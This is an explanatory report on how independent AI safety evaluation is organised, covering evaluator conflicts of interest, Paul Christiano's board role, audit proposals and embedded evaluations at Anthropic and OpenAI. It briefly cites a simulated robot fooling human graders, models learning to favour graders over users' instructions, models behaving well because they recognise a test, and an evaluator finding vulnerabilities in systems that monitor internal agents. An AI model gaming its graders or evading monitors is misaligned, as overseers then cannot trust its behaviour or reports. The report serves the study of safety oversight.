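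However, a correlation between safety scores and capability doesn't prove that a safety test measures only capability. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, and honesty matters even if it improves with general ability. The relationship can also change. When TruthfulQA was introduced in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on OpenAI's honesty tests despite being more capable, so those tests evidently measured something besides capability.

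Dan Hendrycks led the work on ETHICS and later co-wrote *Safetywashing*, which criticised it. People can evidently criticise tools they built, although Hendrycks had no product launch at stake.

The small number of experts also means that an evaluator may hesitate to embarrass a friend or a future employer, even if AI companies don't pay the evaluator's salary. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

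### Paul Christiano on OpenAI's safety committee

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. He would clearly be disqualified if overseers could not share the training of the people they oversee.

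Christiano's reporting line is good, since board members don't work for the chief executive. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the company's board as well, but the OpenAI Foundation describes the role there as that of a non-voting observer.

The finances are less clearly separate. The Foundation has a significant stake in the company, so a delay that hurt the company could also leave the Foundation with less to spend on its charitable work. That gives the Foundation's board some reason to favour releases, regardless of its members' personal investments.

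Christiano's two roles show how few experts there are. Besides sitting on OpenAI's committee, Christiano is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. According to the Foundation, Christiano will avoid a conflict of interest by staying out of all the centre's work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. The appointment to OpenAI's committee therefore leaves the government with one fewer expert to test models.

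Knowing how the training method works is probably more of a help than a threat. In an early OpenAI experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Someone who has seen a model fool its graders this way knows what to look for in a chatbot. Christiano may still have blind spots about a method that took years to develop, but a committee can include people with other backgrounds.

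Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI. METR began as a team there and now evaluates OpenAI. If METR took a serious concern to the committee, Christiano would be one of the members considering it. That connection might make the committee more willing to listen, but it wouldn't bring in anyone with a different way of thinking.

The committee's influence also depends on the rest of the board, which can reverse a release decision. Christiano's appointment doesn't give the company's own safety staff any new power.

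### Separate funding, rotation and internal audit

Separate funding is the easiest remedy to specify. The board could give safety staff a budget that product managers can't cut, and pay them in cash instead of shares. Safety staff would still need the company's computers and models, so a budget that covered salaries but not computing time would leave them dependent on the product team for their tests.

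Rotating staff can help or harm safety oversight, depending on which way they move. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the Navy's reactor programme routinely moved headquarters staff into field positions to keep them familiar with the work. The programme's director also served for at least eight years, which made it easier to refuse people without worrying about the next job. If an AI company moved product engineers into safety reviews for a year, it would get competent reviewers, but they would soon return to working for the managers whose models they had judged. OpenAI appoints members of its Safety Advisory Group for only one year at a time.

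Safety staff would be better protected if people who joined them from product teams could not move back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and their auditors. In a field this small, a long waiting period might keep out many qualified people.

Internal auditors who report to the board can check whether a required test took place and whether anyone changed the pass mark afterwards. They don't need to be alignment researchers to do this, so the shortage of experts matters less. But they couldn't easily judge whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test, and they would still work for the company.

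Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify AI companies' safety claims and to judge their practices as a whole. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely more heavily on what the company provides to audits that would rule out the company having deceived the auditors about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to run an audit at either of the top two levels.

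The proposal also includes a body to oversee the auditors, terms that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under review. Several of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably get some of the auditing work.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license outside organisations to check whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, by two advocates of the bill (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), accepts that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. But it argues that organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio already have much of what is needed, and that what is missing is a system that requires and rewards their work.

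### Evaluators inside the companies

In March 2026 an employee of METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, trying to defeat some of the systems that the company uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is direct evidence against the fifth premise, because an outsider with similar training saw what the builders had missed.

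METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had a harder time at OpenAI that summer. They spent six days investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both companies have since agreed to longer visits. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

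| Evaluator and company | Team or duration | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with an ongoing arrangement planned | Risk assessments, including how fast AI is speeding up AI research | METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
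| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

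These terms are better than earlier ones. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed. Anthropic has no such veto over METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

Redactions can still hide most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check it.

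The same assessment shows how much an evaluator's methods can depend on the company. METR used Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities and estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' were. Overall, METR estimated that the rate had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

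METR could still disagree with its host, as it did about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. This is only modest evidence of independence, because the disagreement didn't require Anthropic to withdraw anything. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the work, although it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year for one person. That gives some support to Gyges' complaint that METR is too small to check Anthropic.

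OpenAI restricts what evaluators can publish from conversations with its staff. If an engineer told Apollo Research that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it another way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

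Some of OpenAI's evaluators have also helped to improve the systems they now assess. Koopman's rule is that an outside team can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry out the assessment, but loses its independence if it does both. Goodfire's findings will go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an independent assessor's.

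Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI to test its methods for preventing deception. The two also jointly reported that models can increasingly favour graders' preferences over users' instructions as training continues. The partnership therefore doesn't seem to have stopped Apollo from reporting unflattering results.

The companies have announced rights for evaluators to investigate and publish, but none to stop a training run or a release. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

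Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and later to a government agency if the company's own governance fails. This would get the information past the managers who want to release a model, but the board would still have to act on it.

NASA once considered a stronger arrangement, suggested by the task force that criticised its safety function in 2002. Certifying a shuttle for flight would require three "keys", one each for NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety organisation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the idea imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop flight preparations.

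An AI company could similarly give an outside evaluator the power to block a release. Koopman argues that requiring a favourable independent assessment before release gives managers who want to meet a deadline a reason to make the product pass. They would also have a reason to pressure the evaluator, so the company would have to give up its power to cancel the agreement if the evaluator refuses approval.
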